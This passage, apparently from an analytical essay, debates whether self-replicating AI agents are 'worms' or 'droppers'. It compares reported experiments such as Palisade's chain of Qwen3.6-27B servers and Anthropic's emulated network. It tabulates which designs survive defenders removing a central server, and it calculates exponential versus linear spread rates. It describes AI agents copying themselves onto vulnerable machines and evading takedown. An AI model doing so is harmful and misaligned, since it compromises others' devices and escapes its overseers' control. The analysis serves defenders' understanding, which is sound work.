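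Ordinary worms don't always send a complete copy at once either. The Morris worm of 1988 began some infections by sending a short program to the new machine. That machine's own compiler translated the program, which then fetched the rest of the worm from the sending computer. This is very close to Bailey's description of a dropper, but people still treat the Morris worm as the standard example of a worm.

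Bailey's prediction about the design is more convincing than his objection to the word. A small installer is much quicker to send than gigabytes of weights, and it runs on devices that could never hold a model. The Toronto worm already worked partly this way, since its copies on weaker machines relied on models running elsewhere in the network. Its builders still called it a worm, and it could keep going without any server of theirs.

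### When the choice of words matters

The dispute over whether to call such a program a "worm" or a "dropper" doesn't affect what a device's owner should do. Bailey recommends the usual precautions of installing updates, isolating devices and choosing good passwords. It also doesn't matter much whether each copy is exact, since polymorphic worms change as they spread and still count as worms.

Bailey's phrase "from elsewhere in the network" leaves open the factual question of whether the instructions come from one central server or from other infected devices. Removing the central server would stop the first kind of system from spreading, but not the second. The other systems also differ in whether removing a central server would stop their spread.

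| System | What defenders switch off | Can the rest keep spreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain of Qwen3.6-27B servers | The first server, after it has started the next agent | Yes |
| Anthropic's emulated network | The server running GLM-5.2 | Probably not, since nobody has shown that the Llama copies can spread |
| Copied agents that use one hosted model | Their access to the model | No, unless they get access to another model |
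| Installers controlled by one server | That server | No |
| Installers that use models on other infected machines | Any one machine | Yes, if another one runs a capable model |
| Groups of devices that each run a split model | One device in a group without spares | The other groups can, if they are capable of spreading |

The source of the weights matters for the same reason. If every new copy has to download them from one public website, removing them from that site prevents further installations, although existing copies keep running. A copy that can send its own weights to the next machine doesn't have this weakness.

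The requirement that an agent install its own weights matters because it affects how fast a worm spreads. The number of infected machines grows exponentially if every copy can make more copies, but only linearly if a strong central model installs weak ones that can't spread.

Suppose that each attempt takes an hour and vulnerable machines never run out. A central agent with Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, making one attempt at a time, would infect about 19 machines in a day. If every copy kept trying, copies with Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33% would multiply by 1.33 every hour. They would overtake the central agent in the seventh hour and number more than 900 after a day. If the central server ran a hundred agents at once, the self-copying system would take about 27 hours to overtake it.
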